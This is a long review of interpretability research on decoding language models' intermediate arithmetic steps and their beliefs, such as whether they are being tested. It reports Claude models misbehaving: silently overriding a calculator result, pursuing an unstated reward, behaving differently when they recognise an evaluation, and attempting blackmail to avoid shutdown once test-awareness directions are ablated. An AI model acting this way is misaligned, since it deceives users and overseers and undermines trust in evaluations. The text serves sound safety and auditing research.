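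### Where 21 and 42 appear

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which the model correctly completes with 49. They applied the J-lens at the last token and tracked the ranks of 21, 42 and 49 across the layers, numbered from 0 (first) to 100 (last). None of the three numbers appears in the first third of the model. They then rise in rank together until about layer 71, where 21 ranks first. The number 42 ranks first about eight layers later, and 49 does so only in the last few layers.

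A language model used as a reading tool could have worked out 21 itself, but it is hard to see how a fixed matrix like the J-lens could add 4 and 17 and then double the result. The order in which the numbers reach first place is therefore good evidence that the values are decodable. The earlier stretch, where all three numbers rise in rank together, is less informative because the lens may be responding to numbers in general.

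The researchers checked the order with an intervention that doesn't use the lens. To replace 21 with another value $v$, they averaged the activations at layer $L$ over many prompts in which the first sum is $v$, subtracted the average over prompts in which it is 21, and added the difference to the residual stream at that one layer:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_L + \big(\bar h_L^{(v)} - \bar h_L^{(21)}\big).$$

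They then compared the score of the answer that $v$ implies with the score of 49. If $v$ is 30, for example, the implied answer is 30 × 2 + 7 = 67. Writing 30 in place of 42 should instead give 30 + 7 = 37, because only the final addition remains.

Replacing the first sum, 21, changed the answer only around layer 71, and replacing the product, 42, changed it only around layer 79. Replacing the final value changed the answer only in the last few layers. These depths match those at which the lens ranks each number first, so the model uses 21 and 42, each within a narrow range of layers. If a tool still found 21 at layer 90, it would be reading a value the model no longer uses.

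### The same sum as an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of a single forward pass. Its nodes are parts of the activations, and its edges estimate how much each part contributed to a later one. Anthropic's researchers made one for the same sum in Claude Sonnet 4.5. At each layer and token position, they split the activation into a remainder and a few J-lens vectors, which became named nodes. They calculated the edges from derivatives while holding the attention patterns fixed. The edges therefore show what information moved between positions but not why the model attended to those positions.

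The numbers 21, 42 and 49 appear in that order at the last token in the graph. The node for 42 receives input from 21 and from a node labelled "doubled", which suggests that the model combined the multiplication sign and the 2 into one operation. The researchers tested this by swapping J-lens vectors at every token position in the upper half of the layers.

| Swap | Calculation that should follow | Predicted answer | Result |
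|---|---|---|---|
| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 | Becomes the top answer |
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 | Becomes the top answer |
| "doubled" → "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 | Becomes the top answer |
| The 7 in the prompt | Final addition with another number | Depends on the number | More likely, but 49 stays on top |
| The 4 or the 17 in the prompt | First addition with another number | Depends on the number | Almost no change |

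The first two swaps are the most convincing. Both write 63 into the model, but the answer differs depending on which intermediate value 63 replaces. A vector that only made the model more likely to say a certain number could not do this. The swap that replaced 21 also counts against the main alternative route, in which the model multiplies out the bracket and computes 8 + 34 + 7. That route has no 21 to replace, so the swap should not have produced 133.

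The researchers conclude from the last row that the first addition takes place outside the part of the activation that the J-lens reads. The model may instead have finished using the 4 and the 17 before the swap began, halfway through its layers. Either explanation could also account for a result from the test with countries, months, animals and number words, where swaps of number words at normal strength failed in all 48 trials. Those numbers were in the prompt, like the 4 and the 17, whereas the model had computed 21 and 42 itself.

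Most of the influence on the answer in this graph passes through the unnamed remainders, and the researchers show only some of the nodes. The node for 21 also includes near misses such as 26 and 29, because the method can pick a nearby number before the exact value has formed. An auditor who reads only one layer might therefore report a wrong subtotal when the model computes the correct one in a later layer.

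For this prompt, the experiments show that 21, 42 and the doubling can be decoded and that the model uses them. The researchers replaced the values but didn't remove them, so they didn't test whether the model needs them.

A model can also compute a value that it doesn't use in its output. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the lens listed words such as "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven", while the model went on copying. When the prompt only mentioned such an expression, without an explicit instruction to concentrate on it, its value still appeared in the lens output on most trials.

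### Models that reason in vectors

Some experimental models, called latent reasoning models, do their intermediate work in vectors instead of written words. The model feeds the vector from its last layer back in as the next input, without first turning it into a token. It does this a fixed number of times and then writes the answer. These models are a useful test for reading tools because there is no written reasoning to inspect, but the steps occur at a few known positions.

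One group of researchers used a method called CODI to train a small model of this kind, based on Llama-3.2-1B. The model learns to solve problems both with written steps and with six rounds of latent reasoning. Training pulls its internal state just before the answer towards the same values in both modes. The researchers wrote 20 templates for three-step problems and filled them with different numbers. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and then each member recruits 2 more people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16, and 8 + 16 = 24.

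The logit lens showed the first result, 8, on the third latent vector and the second result, 16, on the fifth. Across 1,000 prompts, both values had a high probability at these positions, so the lens was good at finding the intermediate results, even when the model's final answer was wrong.

To test whether the model used these vectors, the researchers replaced them with averages from other problems. When those problems had the same intermediate values, accuracy stayed the same. When the values were different, accuracy fell clearly, but only for the third and fifth vectors. The first comparison is a control, which shows that replacing a vector does not in itself lower accuracy. It also shows that the vector contains little else that matters for the answer, because the source problems differed in other respects.

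A fall in accuracy could mean that inserting a value from elsewhere disrupts the model. To test this, the researchers replaced the fifth vector with the average vector for a particular second result and checked whether the model gave the answer which that result implies. It did so far more often than with no replacement or with a random vector. It still didn't do so very often, which is understandable because the prompt and the other vectors still supported the original answer.

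They also tested how well the model could answer from the stored values alone. They blurred the numbers in the prompt by averaging its activations over 50 versions of the same problem, and the model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% on intact prompts. Vectors averaged over other problems with the same intermediate values worked equally well, but vectors with different values didn't help. This makes sense for the recruitment problem, where the last step only adds the two stored values.

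These experiments are about as clear as any in this field in showing that the model uses the recovered values, though they tested one small model on simple templates. The evidence that the model needs those values is weaker. The same trained model can also skip the latent vectors and answer directly, and it then solves 37% of the problems in GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 42% when it uses the vectors. The difference is larger on MultiArith, an easier set, where it solves 68% without the vectors and 83% with them. The model can evidently work out many answers while it reads the prompt, so computing a value on the fifth vector may be one of two ways to reach the answer, either of which is enough.

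### Checking that the latent steps matter before reading them

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, first tested whether models need their latent tokens to reach their answers. They studied four models, made by applying CODI and a similar method, Coconut, to GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B. Coconut starts with a model that writes out its reasoning and replaces the written steps with latent tokens one at a time during training. All four models use six latent tokens, so they inserted the marker that ends the reasoning after zero to five tokens and checked whether the answer was the same as with all six.

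On two sets of logic puzzles, the models rarely needed any of the latent tokens. Coconut's developers had examined which parts of a puzzle its latent tokens represent and suggested that the model explores several paths at once. But the answer is nearly always the same when the latent reasoning is stopped early, so it is doubtful that any such search matters for the answer. Coconut's better scores on these puzzles also almost disappeared when Dilgren and Wiegreffe compared latent reasoning with direct answers from a model trained on the same data, which suggests that the extra training explains most of the improvement.

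GSM8k-Aug, a set of arithmetic word problems, was the only dataset on which all four models needed at least some of their latent tokens, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for reasoning steps only there. For each latent token, they took the ten words or numbers that the unembedding ranks highest. They then searched backwards from the final answer for the numbers that the reference solution combines to reach it. In one problem, someone spends 10 minutes on each of 3 crosswords and 5 minutes on each of 8 sudokus. The solution adds 30 and 40 to get the total time, and each of these numbers ranked first at one of the latent tokens.

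On problems that the models answered correctly, the search found a complete reference solution in 65% to 93% of cases, depending on the model. These rates count numbers in the question as found. If every number must be found in the latent tokens, the rate drops to 65% for Coconut on GPT-2 and to between 8% and 17% for the other three models. Those three mostly store the results of steps rather than the numbers that go into them, which is unsurprising when those numbers are already in the prompt.

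As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions to five other problems with the same number of steps and found at least one in only 2% to 8% of cases. This shows that a list of ten candidates per token is too short to contain just any solution. But these solutions mostly use numbers that the question doesn't mention, so they are at a disadvantage when numbers from the question count as found. Wrong solutions made from the question's own numbers would be a fairer comparison.

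Their second method doesn't need a reference solution. It takes the highest-ranked whole number at each latent token and lists the ways to produce it from earlier results and numbers in the prompt. It then tests each candidate step with three altered prompts. If the proposed step is 10 × 3 = 30, a test might change the 10 to 12 and check whether the top number at that token becomes 36. On 460 suitable problems, Coconut on GPT-2 had a fully verified chain of steps for 93% of its correct answers if one successful test out of three was enough to confirm a step, and for 67% if all three had to succeed. For wrong answers, the rate was up to 62 percentage points lower. The rate for correct answers was also lower with Coconut on Llama, by up to 49 points.

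Changing the prompt is a good test of whether a token holds the result of a particular step, because a number that was there by chance wouldn't change to the step's new result. The test doesn't show that the final answer depends on the token, since the answer would also change if the model computed it from the altered prompt by another route. The work therefore establishes that the latent tokens as a group are needed on some arithmetic problems and that individual steps can be decoded from them. Evidence that the model uses a particular step has to come from experiments that replace the vector.

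Both training methods also give the models worked solutions to learn from, which may be why their vectors are so easy to read. Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that a model that learned latent reasoning without such examples might store its steps in a less readable form.

### When the steps are written out

Most current models write out long calculations. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, examined whether models already have the answer before they start writing. A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The researchers used 10,000 problems to train linear probes at every token position and layer to predict the value of each variable. They tested the probes on 2,000 other problems that shared no equations with the training set, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising that 2 + 3 is 5.

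While Qwen2.5-7B was reading this kind of problem, the best probe found B in 50.5% of cases and A in 17.9%. Once the model was writing its solution, both figures rose to at least 97%. Eight other models behaved similarly. The high accuracy is partly trivial because the value of B soon appears in the text. However, the probes' accuracy began to rise a few tokens before the model wrote the number.

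The researchers also added an equation that the answer doesn't depend on, such as C = 4 + 5. The best accuracy for C was 43.7% while the model was reading, about the same as for B, but only 23.7% while it was writing. They suggest that the model avoids computing what it doesn't need. A more cautious interpretation is that the model treats both variables alike at first, then works out, or just writes down, only the one it needs.

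To test which activations the model uses, Kudo and colleagues moved blocks of activations from one problem's run into another's. This could change the final answer when the activations came from the written solution, especially its later part, but not when they came from the problem statement. So the model uses the written steps, and the answer depends mainly on the most recent ones. If an auditor finds no intermediate value in the problem statement's activations, that isn't evidence of a missing step, because the model may not have computed the value yet.

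These problems use single-digit numbers and a fixed format, with worked examples in the prompt, and the models solved nearly all of them. The finding doesn't extend to every chain of thought. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly derives the correct answer to a geometry problem, 24, but repeatedly writes 48, which is also its final answer. The correct value appears in the text but doesn't determine the output.

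### Competition mathematics without written steps

Researchers also tested whether NLAs can recover a model's reasoning on harder problems. They used about 900 competition problems, roughly 600 from American middle-school contests and 300 from Hungarian high-school contests. The models had to answer immediately, so the researchers helped them by showing ten solved examples and stating each problem five times. The researchers then had an NLA describe the activation at the last token before the answer, about two thirds of the way through the layers. They tested the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B.

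Gemma answered 15% of the problems correctly and Llama 18%. A model that can only guess has no reasoning to recover, so the researchers concentrated on the 123 easiest problems, which Claude Opus 4.5 judged that a typical participant in a demanding American contest could solve within a minute. Gemma and Llama each solved 45 of these.

Five instances of Claude Opus 4.7 graded every description. They judged whether it indicated the method, contained the intermediate values, and gave coherent reasoning that led to the model's output. They also judged whether it predicted the output, contained the correct answer, restated the problem, or explained a mistake. The grades distinguished clear indications from ambiguous ones that a reader could find only by reading charitably, and misleading content had a separate grade.

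The descriptions contained some promising fragments. For the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), Gemma's description included the formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. For the number of diagonals of an octagon, the description included the formula and the answer, 20, but no intermediate values. Gemma may have used the formula to calculate 20, or it may have retrieved a memorized answer along with the formula. The formula became readable one layer before the answer, which is only weak evidence that the formula came first in the calculation.

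However, coherent reasoning was rare. The NLA's descriptions also didn't reliably predict the model's output, but this is weak evidence against the NLA because the output may not have been determined by the layer it described. Linear probes at that layer predicted the first digit of Gemma's answer no better than always guessing "1", whereas probes at the last layer were right about 80% of the time.

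The NLAs' reconstructions were too inaccurate to support the argument the researchers wanted to make, that a step must reflect something in the activation if a description that includes it lets the reconstructor get closer to the activation than any description without it could. The errors were larger than the differences that such details are likely to make. For Qwen, only 10 of the 39 reconstructions on the easy problems it solved were better than a single constant vector, the average for these problems. Correcting an error shared by all the reconstructions brought more than three quarters of them above that baseline. Even so, when the researchers changed only the key number in a problem, Qwen's reconstructions hardly reflected the change. The descriptions evidently distinguish one kind of problem from another but carry almost no information about the numbers.

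Without that argument, it is hard to rule out that the NLA recovers the problem and the likely output by text inversion and then guesses the steps between them. This would also explain why the descriptions were more coherent when the model answered correctly, since it is easier to make up a sensible solution for a right answer than for a wrong one.

One point against this explanation is that the descriptions usually restate the problem poorly, often giving only its general type, and someone who knew only that could not work out the correct intermediate values. But the NLA may recover more of the problem than it writes down. As a direct comparison, the researchers propose having a language model invent many descriptions from the problem and the output, and counting how many attempts it takes before one reconstructs the activation as well as the NLA's description does.

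### Wrong answers and the steering control

Mistakes should be a better test, because a guesser that sees only the text may not know why the model went wrong. Of 763 wrong answers by Gemma, only about 3% had a description that explained the mistake even ambiguously, and two had a reasonably clear explanation.

One of these two looks like a success at first. The problem asks for the smallest positive $n$ such that $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite. The correct answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. According to the description, the model was looking for the smallest Carmichael number, a kind of composite number that passes a common test for primes. The smallest Carmichael number is 561.

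The researchers edited the description to mention powers of two with composite neighbours instead. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to Gemma's activation. Gemma then gave the correct answer, 6, so the edit appears to have worked by removing a mistaken belief about the problem.

Two controls weaken that conclusion. In the first, Claude Opus 4.7 could easily guess the mistake from just the problem and the answer 561, and Gemma guessed it in three of ten attempts when the researchers asked it to invent a description. The second control used 65 problems whose descriptions seemed to contain a mistake that the researchers could edit in the same way. Steering with a problem's own vector corrected 11 of the 65 answers, and steering with the vector from another of these problems, chosen at random, corrected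 10.

A correction was about as likely with an unrelated vector as with the right one (a likelihood ratio of about 1.1), so it is hardly evidence that the description identified the mistake. A plausible explanation is that Gemma was already close to the correct answer on some of these problems, so almost any disturbance could produce it. Steering could also change Llama's answers, but the researchers didn't manage to make them correct. The vectors had little in common with each other, so there is no sign of a general direction for making mistakes.

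The researchers also tried an activation oracle on Qwen3-8B. They had the model write a row of x's before its answer and asked the oracle, "What is the model computing? Show each step." The oracle's answers were less cluttered than the NLAs' descriptions and often scored better. But in many cases, the oracle gave a fluent solution to a different problem, sometimes with the same final answer. When it received activations from the text of the problem, it wrote a solution even if the model's own answer was completely wrong. Some invented solutions earned high grades, apparently because the graders hadn't checked them carefully.

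This test shows that the tools can decode the type of problem, and sometimes the output, from the activation. It doesn't show that they can decode the intermediate steps, because no control rules out that the tools made them up. The steering results don't show that the models used these steps either. The test only used NLAs for open models, so a better-trained NLA for a model that can solve more of the problems might do better, but it would have to pass the same controls.

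### A model that replaced its calculator's answer

In audits, nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took one of their case studies from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to answer an arithmetic question using a calculator rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. It reported 491 without mentioning that the calculator had returned a different number. The user got the right answer, but the same habit would be dangerous if the tool were right and the model wrong.

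The transcript alone is strong evidence that the model computed 491 internally. The number is correct and differs from the calculator's result, and a random slip would be unlikely to produce the right value. An NLA description that mentions a separately computed answer therefore adds little, since anyone who read the transcript could write the same thing. The transcript doesn't show when the model computed 491. The model may have had the answer before it called the calculator and then ignored the result, or it may have noticed that 492 looked wrong and recalculated.

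One could distinguish these accounts by reading the activations at a token before the calculator's reply. The J-lens would suit this better than an NLA, which might do the sum itself. An attribution graph could then show whether the 491 in the answer depends mainly on the original question or on the tokens of the calculator's reply. As with the sum that gives 49, the route in the graph would only be a hypothesis, and one would still have to test it by replacing and then removing the early 491.

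Fraser-Taliente and colleagues support the conclusions of their case studies with other methods, such as steering, attribution graphs or a search of the training data. Anthropic's J-lens researchers later used the same transcript to compare the J-lens with the NLA. They gave an automated auditor, itself based on Opus 4.6, four claims about what the model was doing internally and let it query one of the two tools. A language model then scored the auditor's verdicts and the evidence it cited. The auditor scored about the same with either tool.

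This agreement is weaker than it sounds because the correct verdicts came from the earlier NLA investigation. Every version of the auditor also had both the transcript and a reading tool, so the comparison can't show how many of the four claims someone could have judged from the text alone. Any readout that mentions deception in this case has the same problem, because the difference between 491 and 492 is visible in the transcript. A tool that recovers the text could describe the answer as deceptive whether or not the model represented it that way.

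## Checking what a model believes about its situation

Researchers can't confirm that a model believed it was in a test the way they can confirm arithmetic. When Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 instead of the calculator's 492, anyone could check that 491 was correct. Researchers know which transcripts come from tests, but a model can mistake a test for real use, and a tool that reports this mistaken belief has read the model correctly. Asking the model doesn't settle the matter either, because it may answer dishonestly, or the question may lead it to work out something it hadn't considered during the original run. For example, line lengths appeared in the J-lens only when researchers asked about them.

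### Conditions for calling an internal state a belief

We can infer people's beliefs from their bets. Someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't receive the dollar and may not care about it. But researchers can inspect and alter its activations, so the paper proposes four conditions, each a matter of degree, that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like. The last column of the table applies them to the belief "this is a test".

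| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The reading is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer | It is high when the prompt announces a test |
| Coherence | The reading is consistent under negation, rewording and logical combination | It is low for "this is real use" when it is high for "this is a test" |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading works across subjects | It works for coding tasks, chemistry questions and emails |
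| Use | The model relies on the representation, as one would on a belief, to determine its output | Changing it changes the model's behaviour |

Accuracy is on the list because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model does well. It isn't enough, because other properties, such as being what most Westerners believe, coincide with truth on almost any usable set of statements. Uniformity lets an auditor apply the reading to questions whose answers nobody knows. Use is the hardest criterion to test because the effect of a belief depends on what else the model is doing. A deceptive model needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does but acts on them differently. Likewise, a model that recognises it is being tested might behave better than usual or hide what it can do.

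*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes a functional view of belief, on which one may attribute a belief to a model if doing so helps explain its behaviour. On this view, a model could have a belief without any internal representation for a tool to find. The paper also warns that a model's beliefs change easily with context, and that models tend to treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a tool returns "fictional", the word may reflect the model's view of its situation, the view of a character it is playing, or just the genre of the text.

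A model's answers can also make its beliefs look inconsistent. A model might give an event a 60% chance and then reject a bet that pays two dollars for every dollar staked, although the bet would gain 80 cents per dollar on average. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that such conflicts are much rarer in the most capable models. In weaker models, they sometimes seem to come from one internal variable that the model converts to numbers differently for each kind of question. The paper also finds that beliefs change meaningfully while a model reasons, so a reading at one token may no longer hold a few paragraphs later.

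### What truth probes found

The longest-running attempt to read beliefs uses truth probes, which are trained to separate a model's activations on true statements from those on false ones. Some early probes were over 80% accurate on common facts, but Herrmann and Levinstein found that accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% on negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes therefore met the accuracy condition on one set of sentences but failed the coherence condition.

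A probe trained on labels also learns what the researchers think is true, which may differ from what the model represents as true. Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labels with a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). For each yes/no question, they made one text that answers "yes", $x^+$, and one that answers "no", $x^-$. They then trained a probe $p$ to minimise

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2.$$

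The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term keeps the probe from settling on 50% for both. The hope was that few properties other than the model's knowledge would satisfy both terms.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that every yes/no property of the questions satisfies both conditions. For example, let $h$ be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest, and set $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The first term of the loss is then $[h - (1-(1-h))]^2 = 0$, and the second is also zero because either $h$ or $1-h$ is always 0. A probe can therefore reach zero loss by tracking whether the letter count is even instead of what the model knows, and it will tend to pick up whatever property is most prominent in the activations.

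They confirmed this by having Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, classify film reviews as positive or negative. When they ended each prompt with a randomly chosen "Banana" or "Shed", CCS and two other methods that use no labels did no better than chance at classifying the reviews, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt instead included the opinion of an expert called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion. This second result is more worrying for an auditor, because a probe meant to detect whether the model believes it is being tested might instead detect what someone in the conversation thinks.

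Later work found that the reliability of truth probes depends on the layer, the kind of statement and the prompt. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind, but at layers 4 to 10 they got nearly all the negated statements backwards. A probe that only detects whether the city and the country belong together would make this mistake. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. For statements that require arithmetic or counting, probes could read truth only in later layers. Asking the model to judge whether a statement is correct also changed the direction that the probes found, so a direction fitted with that instruction may not be right for a run without it.

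Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested uniformity and use on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, such as facts, logic or fiction, worked well on the other four. But they were close to chance (an AUC of about 0.55) at detecting when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. The training that turns a model into an assistant seems to be part of the cause, since probes trained on other kinds of truth did better at this in the base model (0.74) than in the assistant (0.62). A probe trained on all the kinds of data together worked on all of them, so the activations contain a general direction for truth. Yet steering along this direction made the model's answers slightly worse, whereas steering along directions specific to one domain made it more confident in right answers relative to wrong ones. The general direction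 therefore best meets the uniformity condition but has weaker evidence of use than the domain-specific directions.

### Changing the belief to test the reading

Researchers can check a truth probe against statements they know to be true or false. They have no such known answers for a model's beliefs about its situation, so they change something that should raise or lower a belief and check whether the reading moves the same way. Any reading that rises with the belief passes this test, whatever its scale.

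*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares two messages in which a user reports that their pain has gone after taking Tylenol. The dose is 1,000 mg in one message, which is standard, and 8,000 mg in the other, which is dangerous. Before the user had asked anything, the J-lens listed "safe" for the lower dose and "dangerous" for the higher one. For the base model, it listed words such as "pain" and "feels" for both. The base model received the same text, so the number in the message can't explain the assessment by itself.

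Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the same logic to evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's response in each transcript, used an NLA to describe the activation at each token, and had a language model grade whether each description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description did. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. A separate grader checked whether the model itself had mentioned a test.

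The researchers first compared tests with real use. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts from internal coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of the transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The 5% threshold is uncertain because two flags in 50 transcripts are compatible with a true background rate of up to about 14%. Small grading errors can also greatly increase the share of transcripts flagged. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, independently of the others, the method would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. At one in a hundred, it would wrongly flag 39%.

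Next, they steered the model by adding a vector to its activations while it worked through six evaluations. The vector was the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that announces a test and on a matched prompt that doesn't. Measured awareness rose on all six evaluations when they added the vector and fell on all six when they subtracted it. This held even on MMLU and GPQA Diamond, two sets of exam questions where the model didn't mention being in a test.

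Finally, they had Claude rewrite the user prompts of 11 evaluations to look like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice question about a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab and wanted to identify it. Measured awareness was equal or lower on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Each of these changes has an alternative explanation. Rewriting a prompt, or comparing a test with real use, changes the text, so the NLA's verbalizer could recover the exam format from the activation and recognise the benchmark even if the target model hadn't. One description that counted as aware reads "Consistent with swebench task format", which fits this explanation well. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, but it adds a "test" vector to the activations that the NLA then describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues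 suspect that a verbalizer with only one activation has less room to make its own inferences than a model with the whole conversation. One check would be to have a text-only guesser judge how much each transcript looks like a test. The NLA adds information where its readings differ from that judgement in a way that predicts the model's behaviour.

The J-lens is a useful second instrument because a fixed matrix can't recognise a benchmark by reasoning about it. Anthropic's J-lens researchers defined a score from two words and a hundred unrelated control words $c$, such as "recipe" and "guitar":

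$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log p(\text{fictional}) + \log p(\text{simulation})\big] - \tfrac{1}{100}\sum_{c}\log p(c),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the lens gives a word. They averaged the score over the layers where the lens is meaningful and repeated the three experiments. Steering moved the score in the right direction on every evaluation. The realistic prompts lowered it on all 11, and on eight the drop was statistically significant. Twelve of the 16 evaluations scored higher than the coding sessions. The score also separated positions that the NLA had flagged in audit transcripts from those it hadn't, with an AUC of 0.85. This makes it unlikely that the NLA's readings come only from the verbalizer's own reasoning. Still, both tools read the same model, and "fictional" could also score high in an ordinary conversation about novels.

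This evidence supports the claim that more test-like conditions produce higher readings, even when the model doesn't mention a test. It doesn't show that the readings are calibrated. Flagging 20% of transcripts doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, because sampling a different number of tokens would give a different percentage.

The NLA method clearly missed some test awareness in the blackmail evaluation, where an AI assistant with access to company emails learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 openly said that this was a test more often than the method flagged it. The main reason seems to be sampling. If the thought of a test were readable at 20 tokens of a 4,000-token response (invented numbers), 50 random tokens would include at least one of them only 22% of the time. Sampling doesn't explain everything, though, because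 the NLA's descriptions didn't mention a test even at tokens right beside the model's own statement. The J-lens score, by contrast, put blackmail among the four highest-scoring evaluations. A low NLA reading is therefore poor evidence that a model believed a scenario was real.

### From the belief to the behaviour

An auditor also wants to know whether the belief affected what the model did, and an NLA's descriptions don't reliably show that. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood audited two released NLAs, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model. He gave the models survey questions with and without pressure, such as a user's stated preference or a claim about what most people chose. A simple classifier based on the words in the NLA's descriptions identified the model's answer almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.98. It could usually identify which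 answer the pressure favored (0.81 or more where Sood could measure it), but it was only slightly better than chance at detecting whether the pressure had changed the model's answer to the suggested one (0.58 to 0.60).

The activations held more information than the descriptions conveyed. On one of the survey datasets, a linear probe on the activations scored 0.77, while a classifier that counted words in the descriptions scored 0.58. The classifier could have missed subtle hints, but another test suggests that training didn't reward the NLA for reporting the pressure's effect. Sood added to each description a true sentence about whether the pressure had worked, and it helped the reconstructor no more than the opposite sentence did.

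Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a belief about rewards affected behaviour by changing it inside the model. The system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in these descriptions, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering vector, and added the vector at a single token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when they added a random vector.

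Because the edit concerned the reward and not the answer, the vector probably didn't work just by promoting odd numbers. This is fairly good evidence that the model used the belief, but the behaviour is fragile. It depends on the size of the reward in the formula, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. A random vector is also a weak control. A vector from an unrelated edit, like the one used in the steering test on competition mathematics, would be a fairer comparison.

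In one experiment of this kind, Anthropic's researchers used the blackmail scenario with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The J-lens listed "fake" and "fictional" at positions early in the prompt. The researchers chose 28 tokens that indicate an artificial situation, including "scenario", "simulation" and "testing", and removed their J-lens directions at every token position in the layers where the lens is meaningful. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

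| | Unmodified model | After the ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Says in its reasoning that this is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

Without the ablation, the model's reasoning typically began by calling the situation a test of its ethics, whereas with it the model treated the shutdown as real and sometimes concluded that blackmail was its only option. The researchers conclude that recognising the test was one cause of the good behaviour. The model still declined in 93% of the ablated runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so recognising the test was not the only cause.

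The ablation may instead have caused blackmail by making the model less careful in general. Removing 28 directions throughout the model could do this whatever those directions represent, and the reported comparison with the unmodified model can't rule it out. The researchers could test for it by removing the directions for 28 unrelated words and counting the blackmail attempts, much as they removed an unrelated country's vector in the experiment on avoiding France. The model's reasoning stayed coherent and usually ethical, which is evidence against severe damage, but a small loss of caution could be enough to produce 13 attempts in 180.

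The fall from 71% to 3% is also weaker evidence than it looks. Removing the J-lens direction for "scenario" should make the model say "scenario" less often even if its view of the situation stays the same. That change in wording might itself affect behavior, because a model that has written "this is a test" reads that sentence as it continues and may decline to blackmail because of it. Researchers could separate this effect from a direct effect of the internal representation by ablating the direction only while the model reads the prompt, or by keeping the model's first sentences fixed. If the ablated model resorted to blackmail even with the sentence about a test left in place, that would suggest the representation affects behavior in ways other than producing that sentence.

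### Why a model answered in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka in despair late at night while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied entirely in Russian. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

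The researchers found the same pattern in five transcripts, each with a different language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the coming reply long before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. Since the belief appeared without any reasonable cue, they suspected a fault in the training data. They found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. A model trained on these examples would learn to guess a user's "real" language from slight hints and answer in it.

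The training data supports the explanation of the behaviour independently of the NLA, but it doesn't confirm that the model had formed the belief by the time the NLA's descriptions mentioned it. When an automated auditor read the same transcript with the J-lens, it found no words specific to Russian before "vodka" and rejected the claim that the model already represented the user as Russian. The J-lens may have missed the belief, since the auditor could use only one layer. Or the NLA may have mentioned the belief before the model formed it. Anthropic usually builds its NLAs from early versions of Claude models. If this one's verbalizer had learned from the same faulty examples, it could have guessed "Russian" from the same slight hints.

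A swap would help to decide which tool was right about the timing. If replacing "Russian" with "Spanish" before the word "vodka" made the model reply in Spanish, the model was already using the belief at that point. The timing mattered less to the developers than the faulty data, which they could correct without settling the question.

### Belief readings in pre-release audits

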